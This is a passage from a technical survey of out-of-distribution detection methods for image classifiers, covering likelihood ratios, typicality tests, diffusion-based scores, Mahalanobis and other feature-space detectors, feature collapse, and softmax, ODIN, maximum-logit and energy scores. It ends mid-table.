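Suppose brightness x runs from 0 to 1 and familiar images have the density 2x. A dark image with x = 0.3 has a density of 0.6, and a bright one with x = 0.9 has a density of 1.8, so the dark image looks more anomalous. If we store the same images as y = x³, the new density is the old one divided by the slope 3x², which gives 2.22 for the dark image and 0.74 for the bright one. The bright image now looks more anomalous, although the images and their probabilities are the same. Anyone who flags low-density images as outliers is therefore assuming that the chosen encoding is the right one.

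The objection also applies to tables, yet likelihood alarms work fairly well on them. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a normalizing flow on 47 tables. Its average AUROC was 85.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best of 13 other detectors. They counted a result as a likelihood failure only if most of the other detectors did clearly better, so they did not count one table on which the flow and most of the others did worse than guessing. They attribute the difference from images to most of the tables having fewer than 100 columns and to the columns being less strongly correlated. Le Lan and Dinh's argument therefore shows that a likelihood alarm can fail, but the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels better explain why it fails so often on images.

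### Dividing by a second likelihood

The encoding problem disappears if the monitor compares two densities of the same image. A change of encoding divides both by the same slope, so their ratio stays the same. If engineers knew the distribution of the novel images, they could use the ratio

p_familiar(x) / p_novel(x),

which is the best possible score for telling the two apart. Plain likelihood is the special case in which p_novel is constant. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, accordingly show that likelihood is the optimal detector if the unfamiliar data are uniformly distributed. Real novel images are nothing like that, because a uniform distribution over pixel values produces noise.

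Nobody knows the real p_novel, so Ren and colleagues substitute a second model, trained on copies of the training images with typically 10–20% of the pixel values replaced at random. This destroys the objects but preserves the general background statistics, so dividing the first model's likelihood by the second's should cancel the background. The AUROC rose from 8.9% to 99.4% for distinguishing clothing from digits, and from 9.5% to 93.1% for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers. On a harder test, using DNA from bacteria discovered after the training data had been collected, the AUROC rose only from 62.6% to 75.5%.

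Choosing the amount of damage requires some unfamiliar data or a simulation of it. For CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues used greyscale versions of the photographs. The method also doesn't always help. According to *Resultant* (2024), the ratio widens the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar images only if the background model gives the unfamiliar ones a higher average likelihood than the familiar ones. That is plausible for plain images such as house numbers, but less so for cluttered ones.

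Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor instead of a second model. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension, their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x).

A higher score means the model does worse relative to the compressor. Suppose a familiar photograph takes 3.4 bits under the model and 5.5 under the compressor, and a house number takes 2.4 and 3.6. Their scores are −2.1 and −1.2, so the house number now ranks as more anomalous. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) treats both corrections as likelihood ratios with different substitutes for p_novel.

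The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. The two-sided score flags images whose likelihood is far above or below the average, which is a simple typicality test for single images.

| Unfamiliar images | Glow, plain likelihood | Glow, two-sided | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8.3% | 84.5% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 68.9% | 93.1% | 87.0% |
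| Faces (CelebA) | 62.1% | 45.8% | 86.3% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 57.6% | 73.6% | 53.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 58.5% | 71.6% | 58.9% |

The correction works well on house numbers and traffic signs. But on CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday photographs similar to CIFAR-10 but with other classes, the corrected PixelCNN++ score is barely better than guessing. Glow's 73.6% looks better, though part of it comes from the difference between images the model was trained on and images it wasn't. Serrà and colleagues compared each collection with the CIFAR-10 training images, and by that measure CIFAR-10's own test images had an AUROC of 61.8%. The result can also depend on the compressor, as with Glow trained on clothing, where the AUROC for digits was 99.7% with one compressor and 49.3% with another.

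### Testing for typicality

The full typicality test by Nalisnick and colleagues works on a batch of M images. It compares their average negative log-likelihood with the average H for the training images and raises an alarm if

|(1/M) Σ (−log p(x_m)) − H| > ε.

To set ε, they draw many random batches from familiar images held back from training and see how far those averages stray from H.

The test cannot detect unfamiliar images whose likelihoods match those of familiar ones. The faces in the table come close to this, since their two-sided AUROC is slightly below 50%. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that it is more likely to matter when the model's distribution is broad. Kirichenko and colleagues object to using batches because they consider it unrealistic that the images in a batch would be either all familiar or all unfamiliar.

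### Removing noise instead of measuring density

Diffusion models can be used to test for outliers without computing likelihoods. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from its training images. To test a new image, a monitor adds noise, uses the model to remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. The test works only if the model restores familiar images better than unfamiliar ones.

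Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show that this can also go wrong. For the best possible denoiser of familiar images, they split the difference in average error into two parts:

error on novel − error on familiar = (difficulty of novel − difficulty of familiar) + mismatch.

The difficulty is the error that would remain even with a denoiser made for that kind of image. The mismatch is the extra error from using a denoiser made for a different kind, and it is never negative. But if the novel images are much easier to denoise, their total error can still be lower than that of familiar images.

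A single pixel value can show this. Suppose the familiar values are −1 and 1, equally often, and the novel value is 0. Under heavy noise, the noisy value gives little information about which familiar value it came from, so the denoiser minimises its average squared error by outputting a value close to 0. Its error is then about 1 for the familiar values and almost 0 for the novel one. With little noise, the denoiser outputs a value close to −1 or 1, so the error is larger for the novel value, as intended.

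DUO, the method Javid and colleagues propose, adds a second signal by nudging the noisy image in 32 random directions and measuring how strongly a middle layer of the denoiser responds. In the example, the denoiser's output is most sensitive near 0, where a small nudge can tip it towards −1 or 1, so the novel value stands out even when the denoiser reconstructs it well.

They compared the methods on all 12 pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and faces, with one collection as the familiar data and another as the unfamiliar. The table shows the average AUROC and the results for three of the pairings, with the familiar collection listed first. EigenScore, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, measures the denoiser's uncertainty about the clean image.

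| Method | Average of 12 | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion likelihood | 58.4% | 54.5% | 55.8% | 48.0% |
| Complexity correction | 57.6% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 46.0% |
| Typicality test | 70.1% | 71.4% | 55.8% | 53.8% |
| Diffusion reconstruction | 81.7% | 94.4% | 61.8% | 46.2% |
| EigenScore | 83.8% | 81.0% | 88.0% | 64.2% |
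| DUO | 89.7% | 98.6% | 87.6% | 65.7% |

The complexity correction, which had helped a lot with Glow, made no real difference here. Reconstruction was much better on average, but it was worse than guessing when CIFAR-100 was familiar and CIFAR-10 was not. DUO had the best average, though Javid and colleagues ran the comparison themselves. It still scored only 54.4% when CIFAR-100 was familiar and the unfamiliar images were faces, which a person could easily tell apart from most of CIFAR-100.

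Speed has improved more clearly. On a data-centre graphics processor, reconstruction took 3.6 seconds per image, EigenScore 9.5 seconds and DUO 0.28 seconds. Even DUO would be too slow for a camera that records 25 frames per second, unless DUO skipped frames or ran on several processors.

### Generative detection in 2025 and 2026

Likelihood alone is still unreliable in newer models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that diffusion models can calculate the likelihood exactly, but that it has the same limitations as in earlier models. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes generative models as weaker than dedicated discriminative detectors, which learn to tell classes apart, and attributes this to generative models' tendency to give unfamiliar images high likelihoods.

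A model that fits the familiar data more closely is not necessarily a better detector either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a density model of a classifier's features that got steadily better at detecting novel classes as its fit to familiar test images got worse.

Generative detectors need no class labels, so they can monitor data that nobody has sorted into categories. But engineers must train a separate generative model on the familiar images, which Javid and colleagues say can be resource-intensive, or impractical when there are few images. If a trained classifier already exists, using its features takes fewer resources, and those features depend more on what the picture shows. Kirichenko and colleagues found that even flows detected outliers better when trained on such high-level features instead of pixels.

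## Testing the network's hidden features instead of pixels

A feature-distribution test can compare features from the network's penultimate layer instead of pixels. It stores an ECDF for each feature, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

Testing hidden features instead of pixels reduces the number of comparisons, but that alone helps little. ResNet-34, a common convolutional network, has 512 penultimate-layer features, while SafeML II compares 2,700 pixel values. With 15 images and a Bonferroni correction, the KS distance needed for an alarm falls only from 0.62 to 0.58. The larger benefit comes from what the features measure.

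Features tolerate small movements much better than pixels do. A ResNet ends by averaging each activation map over all positions, which gives one feature per map. Consider the 5 × 5 images with a black stroke again, with black as 1 and white as 0, and a 3 × 3 filter with weights of 1 in its middle column and −½ in the outer two. Once the network has set negative sums to zero, the filter's average is 1 for a vertical stroke in the middle of the image. It is still 1 when the stroke moves one pixel to the right, and it is 0 for a horizontal stroke. The pixel test gave the shifted stroke a larger distance than the novel symbol, 0.40 against 0.32. On this feature the KS distances are 0 and 1, which is the right way round. (The tolerance has limits, because a vertical stroke at the very edge of the image also gives 0.)

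Training also favours features that help to tell the known classes apart, because each logit is a weighted sum of the features. The shape of the digits helps to identify a speed-limit sign, while the hedge behind it usually doesn't. A hedge therefore no longer outweighs a digit just by covering more pixels, although background can still affect the features, especially if it happened to appear with certain classes in the training images.

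### A traffic sign left out of training

*Keep your Distance* tried SafeML on last-layer features of traffic signs. The convolutional network labelled 99.73% of the signs correctly, which left very few errors to study, so the researchers removed one class from the training data and treated it as out of scope. Accuracy fell to 97.5%. They compared groups of correctly and incorrectly labelled signs with the training data, varying the group size. A suitable threshold completely separated the correctly labelled groups from the incorrectly labelled ones. Most of the errors were signs from the missing class, so this is fairly direct evidence that the features of a novel class can differ from those of the known classes.

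As with the misread 60 km/h signs, however, the researchers needed the true labels to form the groups. A monitor in use would receive images of the missing class mixed with all the others. If accuracy on the other signs stayed at 99.73%, the drop to 97.5% means that about 2.2% of the test images were novel. At that share, even with a perfect feature, it would take about 3,700 images to get a significant KS distance.

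The paper also proposes choosing the batch size by power analysis. The engineers first use Cohen's d, the difference between two datasets' means divided by their standard deviation, to measure how much the datasets differ. They then calculate how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of that size with a chosen probability. A comparison of two means at the 5% level with 80% power needs about 15.7/d² samples per group.

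The researchers applied this to data from CARLA, a driving simulator, with simulated drivers who were safe, moderate or dangerous. The largest result was 91 samples. They multiplied it by 1.3 as a safety margin and chose 120, which is four seconds of simulation at 30 frames per second. By the formula above, 91 samples would correspond to a d of about 0.4.

Using this number for novel classes has three problems. Cohen's d measures only a difference in means, so it would be zero for the earlier samples 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 1, 2, 6, 10, 11, which differ only in spread. The researchers also measured d between the training and test data, and a novel class that makes up a small part of a batch may shift the mean by far less. Finally, 120 consecutive frames are far from independent.

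To set the threshold, the researchers start with the average distance between the test samples the model got wrong and a random subset of the training data. They then raise it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and count correct and false alarms. An alarm is correct if every answer in the batch was wrong, and false if at least 80% were right. Batches between these extremes don't count, which makes the task easier than it would be on the road. With moderate drivers, this method produced a suitable threshold for every distance except KS. With dangerous drivers, the trade-off between correct and false alarms was much worse.

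### Distance from the known classes

The same features can also give each image its own OOD score, without a batch. The best-known method comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) and uses the Mahalanobis distance. For an image with features z, the score is

M(z) = min over k of (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ),

where μₖ is the average feature vector of class k. The covariance matrix Σ describes how features vary around their class averages, and all the classes share it. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula simply divides each squared deviation by the variance of that feature and adds up the results.

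Suppose a class has its average at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.01. An image at (2, 0.5) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 + 0.5²/0.01 = 26, while one at (4, 0) has 4²/4 = 4. The second image is about twice as far from the average in ordinary distance, but the first is more unusual for the class. Images from the class sometimes differ from the average by 4 along the first feature, but almost never by 0.5 along the second.

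The 2018 version calculates a distance at every layer. It also changes each pixel very slightly to bring the image closer to the nearest class, then measures the distance again. According to *Igeood* (2022), a logistic regression then uses a mix of familiar and OOD images to learn each layer's weight. The weights may therefore suit only the kind of novelty in that mix. The covariance matrix often has no inverse, in which case the method uses the pseudo-inverse. Many later versions use only the penultimate layer.

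Using one covariance matrix for all classes assumes that they have the same shape in feature space. *GHOST* gives each class its own variances but ignores correlations between features. It reports that detection can work far better for some classes than for others, so a detector with a good average score can still miss nearly all the outliers that resemble certain classes.

A variant called the relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, M₀, which measures how far the image lies from the average of all the training data, regardless of class:

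R(z) = M(z) − M₀(z).

Some features vary just as much within a class as across the whole training set, so they don't help distinguish classes. Subtracting M₀ cancels their contribution to the score, much as dividing by a background model cancels the background in a likelihood ratio. In the example, suppose the overall average is also at (0, 0), and the variances across all classes are 4 and 1. The image at (2, 0.5) then has M₀ = 1.25 and keeps a score of 24.75. The image at (4, 0) has M₀ = 4, so its score drops to 0. Unfortunately, a bizarre image at (20, 0) also scores 0, because its M₀ is 100, the same as its squared distance.

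Nearest-neighbour detectors make no assumption about the shape of a class. They store the features of the training images and score a new image by its distance to, say, the 50th-closest of them. The image at (4, 0) would have plenty of neighbours because familiar images spread out along that axis. These detectors need much more memory than a Mahalanobis detector. Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes, compared with about 25 megabytes for a Mahalanobis detector's class averages and covariance matrix. Engineers can store only a sample of the training features, but this loses some detail.

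### Residuals, p-values and boxes

Training features usually vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A subspace detector finds the main directions by principal component analysis and measures how much of a new image's feature vector lies outside them. If the columns of P are the main directions and z is measured from the average of the training features, the residual is

r(z) = ‖z − PPᵀz‖.

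If familiar images vary only in the first two of three feature directions, an image with features (1, 1, 3) has a residual of 3, but an image with features (50, 50, 0) has a residual of 0, however unusual it is. ViM, a widely used detector, combines the residual with the logits.

MaSF applies the ECDF idea to single images. Its name stands for its three steps, max, Simes and Fisher. For each activation map in each layer, it takes the largest value and uses the ECDF of the training images to calculate how unusual that value is, as a p-value. Within a layer, it combines the p-values by Simes' method, which sorts n of them from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th by n/i and takes the minimum. For p-values of 0.01, 0.4 and 0.9, this gives the smallest of 0.03, 0.6 and 0.9, so the layer's p-value is 0.03. Fisher's method then combines the layers with the sum

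−2 Σ ln p,

which grows as the p-values shrink. A second layer with a p-value of 0.2 would bring the sum to 10.2. If the layers were independent, this would correspond to an overall p-value of 0.037. They are not, since each layer works on the output of the one before, so the monitor has to compare the sum with sums for familiar images held back from training. MaSF can use many layers without storing covariance matrices. But because it looks up each map's value separately, it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, as pixel ECDFs do.

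Box monitors, which are simpler still, record the smallest and largest value of each feature in the training data and flag an image whose features fall outside these ranges. One box per class is usually too loose. In the example of two pixels that always match, the known images lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the smallest box around them also contains the novel images at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Splitting each class into clusters and giving each cluster its own box solves this. The original box monitor did this, but it used only one layer and could only accept or reject an image.

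Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, extended the idea to convolutional layers. They summarise each activation map by its smallest value, its largest value and the share of positions where it is positive, because recording a range for every position would make the monitor sensitive to movement again. Their score is the number of values outside the box, taking the box of the predicted class that gives the lowest count. Another version adds up how far outside the values are. When the classifier is unsure of the class, they average the scores for all the classes, weighted by softmax probability.

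Yahiaoui and colleagues also tested which layers are worth monitoring. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, extending the monitor from the penultimate layer to the last three convolutional layers of each block raised the far-OOD AUROC from 83.5% to 90.0% but lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 77.1%. They attribute this to earlier layers responding to edges, colours and textures. A picture of a house number differs from the training images in these features, while a photograph of an unfamiliar animal has much the same ones.

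An activation-pattern monitor keeps even less information, recording only whether each neuron is positive. It flags an image whose pattern differs from every stored pattern for its class in more than a few neurons.

| Detector | Input | Stored data | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features from one or more layers | Class averages and a shared covariance matrix | Classes with different shapes; features of very different lengths |
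| Relative Mahalanobis | The same | The same, plus the overall average and covariance | Novelty in directions unrelated to class |
| Nearest neighbours | Usually penultimate-layer features | Features of the training images | Large memory; novel images close to familiar ones |
| Subspace residual | Penultimate-layer features | Average and main directions | Novelty inside the subspace |
| Per-layer p-values (MaSF) | Largest value in each activation map | ECDFs for each map | Odd combinations of ordinary values |
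| Boxes | Features and summaries of activation maps | Ranges for each cluster | One odd training image can stretch a box |
| Activation patterns | Which neurons are positive | On/off patterns for each class | Odd strengths in an ordinary pattern |

The next table gives AUROCs for some of these detectors with two ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Normalising features means scaling each feature vector to length 1 before measuring distances. The figures for normalised features come from *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026), and the others come from Yahiaoui and colleagues, who used the same benchmark.

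| Detector | ResNet-50, near-OOD | ResNet-50, far-OOD | ViT-B/16, near-OOD | ViT-B/16, far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis | 55% | 74% | 79% | 93% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 75% | 95% | 80% | 93% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77% | 86% | 80% | 93% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 76% | 85% | 80% | 93% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71% | 90% | 74% | 91% |
| Boxes, averaged over classes | 79% | 95% | 82% | 92% |

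On ResNet-50, the plain Mahalanobis distance was hardly better than guessing on near-OOD images, and normalising the features added about 20 points. With normalised features, switching to the relative distance lowered the score on far-OOD images by ten points, which fits the example of the image at (20, 0). On the transformer, normalisation made almost no difference. The ranking of these detectors on one network is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another. The boxes did best on near-OOD images with both networks, though Yahiaoui and colleagues were testing their own method.

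### When two signs become the same point

All of these detectors depend on what the network has kept. Suppose every 60 km/h sign in the training data has a red rim, and the network learns to recognise it by the digits alone. A new country uses the same digits with a blue rim to mean something else. If the network f discards colour, the red sign x₁ and the blue sign x₂ have the same features, so for any score S,

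f(x₁) = f(x₂) implies S(f(x₁)) = S(f(x₂)).

No test on these features can separate the two signs, regardless of the distance measure or the number of images, although a crude test on the pixels would detect the change immediately.

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps unfamiliar images to the same features as familiar ones. Ordinary training does little to prevent it. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, points out that naming one of k classes takes only log₂ k bits of information, rounded up. For 43 traffic signs that is six bits, so a network could in principle discard nearly everything else about the image and still classify it perfectly.

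Neural collapse, despite its similar name, concerns the familiar images. When training continues long after the network labels every training image correctly, the features of each class contract towards a single point. These points spread out evenly, so with three classes they end up equally far from their common centre and 120° apart. This can help a detector, because a novel image that lands between the points is easy to spot. Some recent detectors rely on neural collapse, including NECO, which measures how much of a feature vector's length lies in the subspace that familiar images occupy. But the contraction removes differences within each class, so a novel image that lands on one of the points looks exactly like a member of that class. Having so little variance within each class can also make the inverse covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance unstable.

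To measure how much information real networks discard, Garrepalli trained classifiers on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes and on 80 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, and treated the rest as novel. He then trained a random forest to separate known from novel images using only the network's features. He calls this an oracle because, unlike a real monitor, it is trained on labelled examples of the novel classes. A further oracle used features from a network trained on both the known and the novel classes. The table gives the AUROC for networks trained in the usual way, with softmax.

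| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best ordinary score (largest logit) | 77.6% | 71.7% |
| Oracle on the same features | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Oracle on features trained with all classes | 98.7% | 82.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the features contained much more information about novelty than the ordinary score used, so the collapse was far from complete. Garrepalli concludes that better scores are the more promising direction for research. That may be optimistic, because the oracle had advance information about which novel classes to expect, and a monitor without it has to detect differences in every possible direction. However, a better model than a random forest might have extracted even more information from the features, so the oracle's result is not a strict upper limit, although Garrepalli treats it as one.

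He also trained networks to reconstruct the picture from the same features they used to classify it, which forces them to keep more detail. The CIFAR-10 oracle rose to 98.3%, but the best ordinary score rose only to 78.7%, so the features contained extra information that the ordinary scores couldn't use.

General-purpose outlier detectors did even worse. The local outlier factor, which compares an image's distance from its neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own, scored 44% on both datasets with the softmax features. In these networks, the novel images were apparently closer together than the familiar ones. The method works well on many tabular datasets, where an outlier usually lies away from the rest of the data.

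### The familiarity hypothesis

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) offers an explanation for results like these. It proposes that detectors that flag an image when its largest logit is low work mainly because novel images lack the features the network has learned, and hardly at all because the network detects new ones. For example, a network trained on cars and dogs has features for wheels and ears. A picture of a teapot activates few of them, so every logit stays low, even though no feature responds to the spout.

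Several observations support this. Feature vectors tend to be shorter for novel images than for familiar ones. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, familiar images had about ten features with values above 1, and novel images had only about six. Plots of the features show the known classes in separate clusters away from the centre and most of the novel images in the middle. This would explain why the local outlier factor failed, since the novel images lie close to one another.

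Dietterich and Guyer also checked whether the missing features belong to the object itself. They trained a classifier on eight classes from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs that marks each object's outline, and held out seven other classes as novel. They blurred the object in each familiar image and recorded which features changed, since a feature that weakened must have been responding to the object. They then compared each novel image's largest logit with the average logit for the predicted class and worked out which features caused the shortfall.

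The image with the lowest logit had a total shortfall of 7.5. Features that respond to known objects and count in favour of the class accounted for 6.2 of it. Another 1.1 came from features that are normally inactive when the object is present and count against the class when active. The remaining features, including any that respond to an object and count against the class, contributed 0.2. Across all 857 novel images, the first group caused nearly all the variation in the score.

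They derived three predictions from the hypothesis and tested them:

- Hiding part of a familiar object should make it look novel. When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%.
- Training on additional classes should help, because the network learns more specific features. With ten known CIFAR-100 classes, adding 80 others to the training raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, even though the score still used only the ten known logits.
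- The largest logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, because it uses only the features that matter for each class. It did so on all five of their datasets, for example by 88.3% to 59.7% on CIFAR-10.

The last prediction has not held up well on newer networks. In Shin and Kim's experiments on near-OOD images, the plain Mahalanobis distance scored 79.0% on ViT-B/16, compared with 68.3% for the largest logit. On ResNet-50, the largest logit still did better, at 76.5%, but the normalised Mahalanobis distance was within two points. Differences in length between feature vectors distort distances and probably caused part of the original gap. The poor performance of distances is therefore weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seemed in 2022. These results don't refute the hypothesis, though, because a distance from the class average also grows when expected features are missing.

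Garrepalli's oracle is harder to reconcile with a strong version of the hypothesis. If novel images differed from familiar ones only in having weaker features overall, the largest logit would capture most of the difference, and a random forest on the same features could not do so much better. The pattern of activity must contain more information, even if it comes entirely from features that the network learned for other purposes. The PASCAL experiment shows how one common score works, but not what a better score could do with the same features.

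The practical consequences are the same either way. Such a detector may flag a stop sign half hidden by a branch, because many of the usual features are missing. It may also accept a picture that contains a familiar sign next to an unfamiliar one, because the familiar sign activates all the usual features. Dietterich and Guyer suggest first locating each object and then scoring the objects separately. They also suggest a detector for "interesting image content" of any kind, which could raise an alarm when a region clearly contains something but activates few known features.

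Novel classes that closely resemble known ones are the hardest to detect, because hardly any expected features are missing. For example, a novel 40 km/h sign lacks only the "6" of a known 60 km/h sign. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a network classifies a very similar novel class as a known one with high confidence.

### Differences within a single class

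Shin and Kim describe far-OOD images as failing to activate many of the features typical of their predicted class, whereas near-OOD images activate them about as strongly as familiar images do. A score that measures the overall strength of these activations will therefore miss near-OOD images. Shin and Kim's method, PLUS, instead measures whether the features activate in their usual proportions.

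It has four steps.

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each feature vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, learns 6,144 directions from the normalised features of the training images.
2. For each class, PLUS selects the 16 directions that are most active in its training images. These define a 16-dimensional subspace for that class.
3. For a new image, PLUS projects the features into the subspace of the predicted class and calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class average there, using that class's own covariance matrix.
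4. It puts this distance and the score of an existing detector on a common scale and adds them, giving the new distance half the weight of the existing score.

Giving every class its own covariance matrix is difficult with 2,048 features, because a class with 1,300 training images has too few to estimate the full matrix. It is easy with 16 features. Suppose two of the 16 features always rise and fall together in 60 km/h signs. An unfamiliar sign that activates one strongly and the other weakly would stand out, even if its total activity were normal.

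Shin and Kim added the signal to 18 existing detectors on seven ImageNet networks, and the near-OOD AUROC rose in all 126 combinations. The gains were largest for detectors that had performed poorly. The normalised Mahalanobis distance, already one of the strongest, improved from 79.9% to 81.1% on ViT-B/16 and from 74.7% to 78.2% on ResNet-50. Adding a second existing detector instead of the signal usually helped less, so the improvement does not come only from combining two scores.

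They also tested which parts of the method matter. The improvement disappeared when they used 16 random dimensions instead of the selected ones. It almost disappeared on ResNet-50 when they kept the selected dimensions but used one covariance matrix for all classes. The sparse autoencoder seems less important, because choosing each class's directions by ordinary principal component analysis worked slightly better on two of the three main networks, though worse on ResNet-50.

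The improved detectors still make many mistakes. With PLUS, the normalised Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 64% on near-OOD images for ViT-B/16 and 67% for ResNet-50. PLUS also uses only the 16 dimensions of the predicted class, so it detects some obviously foreign images poorly. Close-up photographs of textures, which contain no object, deviated little within those dimensions. On ViT-B/16, adding PLUS made nine of the 18 detectors worse at recognising textures, by up to 1.8 points.

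## Scoring the classifier's outputs

Detectors that score features have to store class averages, ranges or training features. A detector that scores the final layer's outputs needs only a threshold and the logits, which the network computes anyway.

### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest output score is the one that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

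MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ,

where pₖ is the softmax probability of class k. The monitor flags the image if this value is below the threshold.

The threshold has to be set using familiar images, because unfamiliar ones can get high probabilities too. A digit classifier gave letters in various typefaces an average probability of 92%, but the score still separated them from digits with an AUROC of 85%. The AUROC was 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on photographs of scenes. The same score separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. This helps a monitor meant to catch any wrong answer, but a low score doesn't show whether an image is unfamiliar or merely ambiguous. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the baseline as hard to beat.

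The main weakness of maximum softmax probability (MSP), as in the traffic-sign example, is that softmax doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits. Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits (5, 1, 0) and another (10, 6, 5). The top class leads the others by 4 and 5 in both cases, so the top probability is 0.976 for both images. If most familiar images have a top logit near 10, the first image is suspicious, but its MSP is ordinary.

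### Temperature and a nudge to the pixels

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a three-step method that keeps the softmax probability but changes how the monitor computes it.

1. Divide every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax: Sₖ(x; T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).
2. Work out how the top probability S would respond to each pixel, and move every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises it: x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ log S(x; T)).
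3. Run the altered image x̃ through the network and flag the original if the new top probability, again at temperature T, is below the threshold.

Ordinary softmax has T = 1, while Liang and colleagues often used T = 1,000. At that temperature, all the probabilities are close to 1/N for N classes, and only the order in which they rank the images matters. That order depends almost entirely on the winner's average lead over the other classes,

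U(x) = Σ (z_max − zᵢ) / (N − 1),

where the sum runs over the other N − 1 classes.

At a temperature of 1, the logits (5, 1, 0) and (5, 1.3, −3) both give a top probability of 0.976, because a class that is eight points behind adds almost nothing to the softmax sum. But the top logit leads the others by an average of 4.5 in the first case and 5.85 in the second, so at a high temperature the second image scores as more familiar. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in a real network. For a photograph of a dog, the "cat" logit was close behind the "dog" logit, and the vehicle logits were far below. For an unfamiliar image, one logit was large and the rest were close together. Raising the temperature improved detection up to about T = 100 and made little difference after that.

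Nudging the pixels works because it raises the top probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. For a small ε, the log of the top probability rises by about ε times the sum of its absolute slopes with respect to the pixels. These slopes tended to be larger for familiar images, even when compared with unfamiliar images that started with the same top probability. The nudge requires a backward pass through the network and a second forward pass for every image.

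ODIN reduced the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with patches cut from TinyImageNet photographs as the unfamiliar images. For a CIFAR-100 network and whole TinyImageNet photographs, it reduced the FPR95 from 82.2% to 44.3%. ODIN barely helped in the experiment closest to the case of an unknown traffic sign, in which Liang and colleagues trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as novel classes. The FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1% for one network, and with ODIN it was about 78% for two others.

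Liang and colleagues also chose T and ε separately for each unfamiliar collection, using 1,000 of its images, which a monitor in use would not have. They report that the choice of tuning images hardly matters, but *Generalized ODIN* (2020) treats the need for unfamiliar images as a flaw and proposes a way to choose ε from familiar images alone.

### Maximum logit and energy

A high temperature doesn't help separate the logits (5, 1, 0) from (10, 6, 5), because the largest logit leads the others by an average of 4.5 in both. The simplest way to separate them is to skip softmax and use the largest logit as the score, which is 5 for one image and 10 for the other. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) introduced this score, the maximum logit, for classifiers with hundreds of classes.

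Such classifiers often have classes that look alike. Suppose a network trained on many dog breeds gives two similar breeds a logit of 10 each for the same photograph. Softmax splits the probability between them, so the top class gets only about 50%, but the maximum logit is still 10. An MSP monitor may therefore flag the photograph, even though the network has clearly recognised a dog. In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), the maximum logit beat the softmax probability on all three measures, both for a classifier of ImageNet objects and for one of scenes. The maximum logit also suits networks that can give an image several labels and therefore have no softmax.

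Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits, the energy:

E(x) = −T log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T).

With the temperature T at its usual value of 1, the monitor adds up the exponentials of the logits and takes the logarithm of the sum. It flags the image if the result, the negative energy, is too low. For logits of (5, 1, 0) the negative energy is 5.02, and for (10, 6, 5) it is 10.02.

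The negative energy is never below the largest logit. With T = 1, the difference is at most log N, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The two scores therefore differ mainly when several classes have logits close to the largest. In the example of the two dog breeds, the negative energy is about 10.7.

| Score | (5, 1, 0) | (10, 6, 5) | (5, 1.3, −3) |
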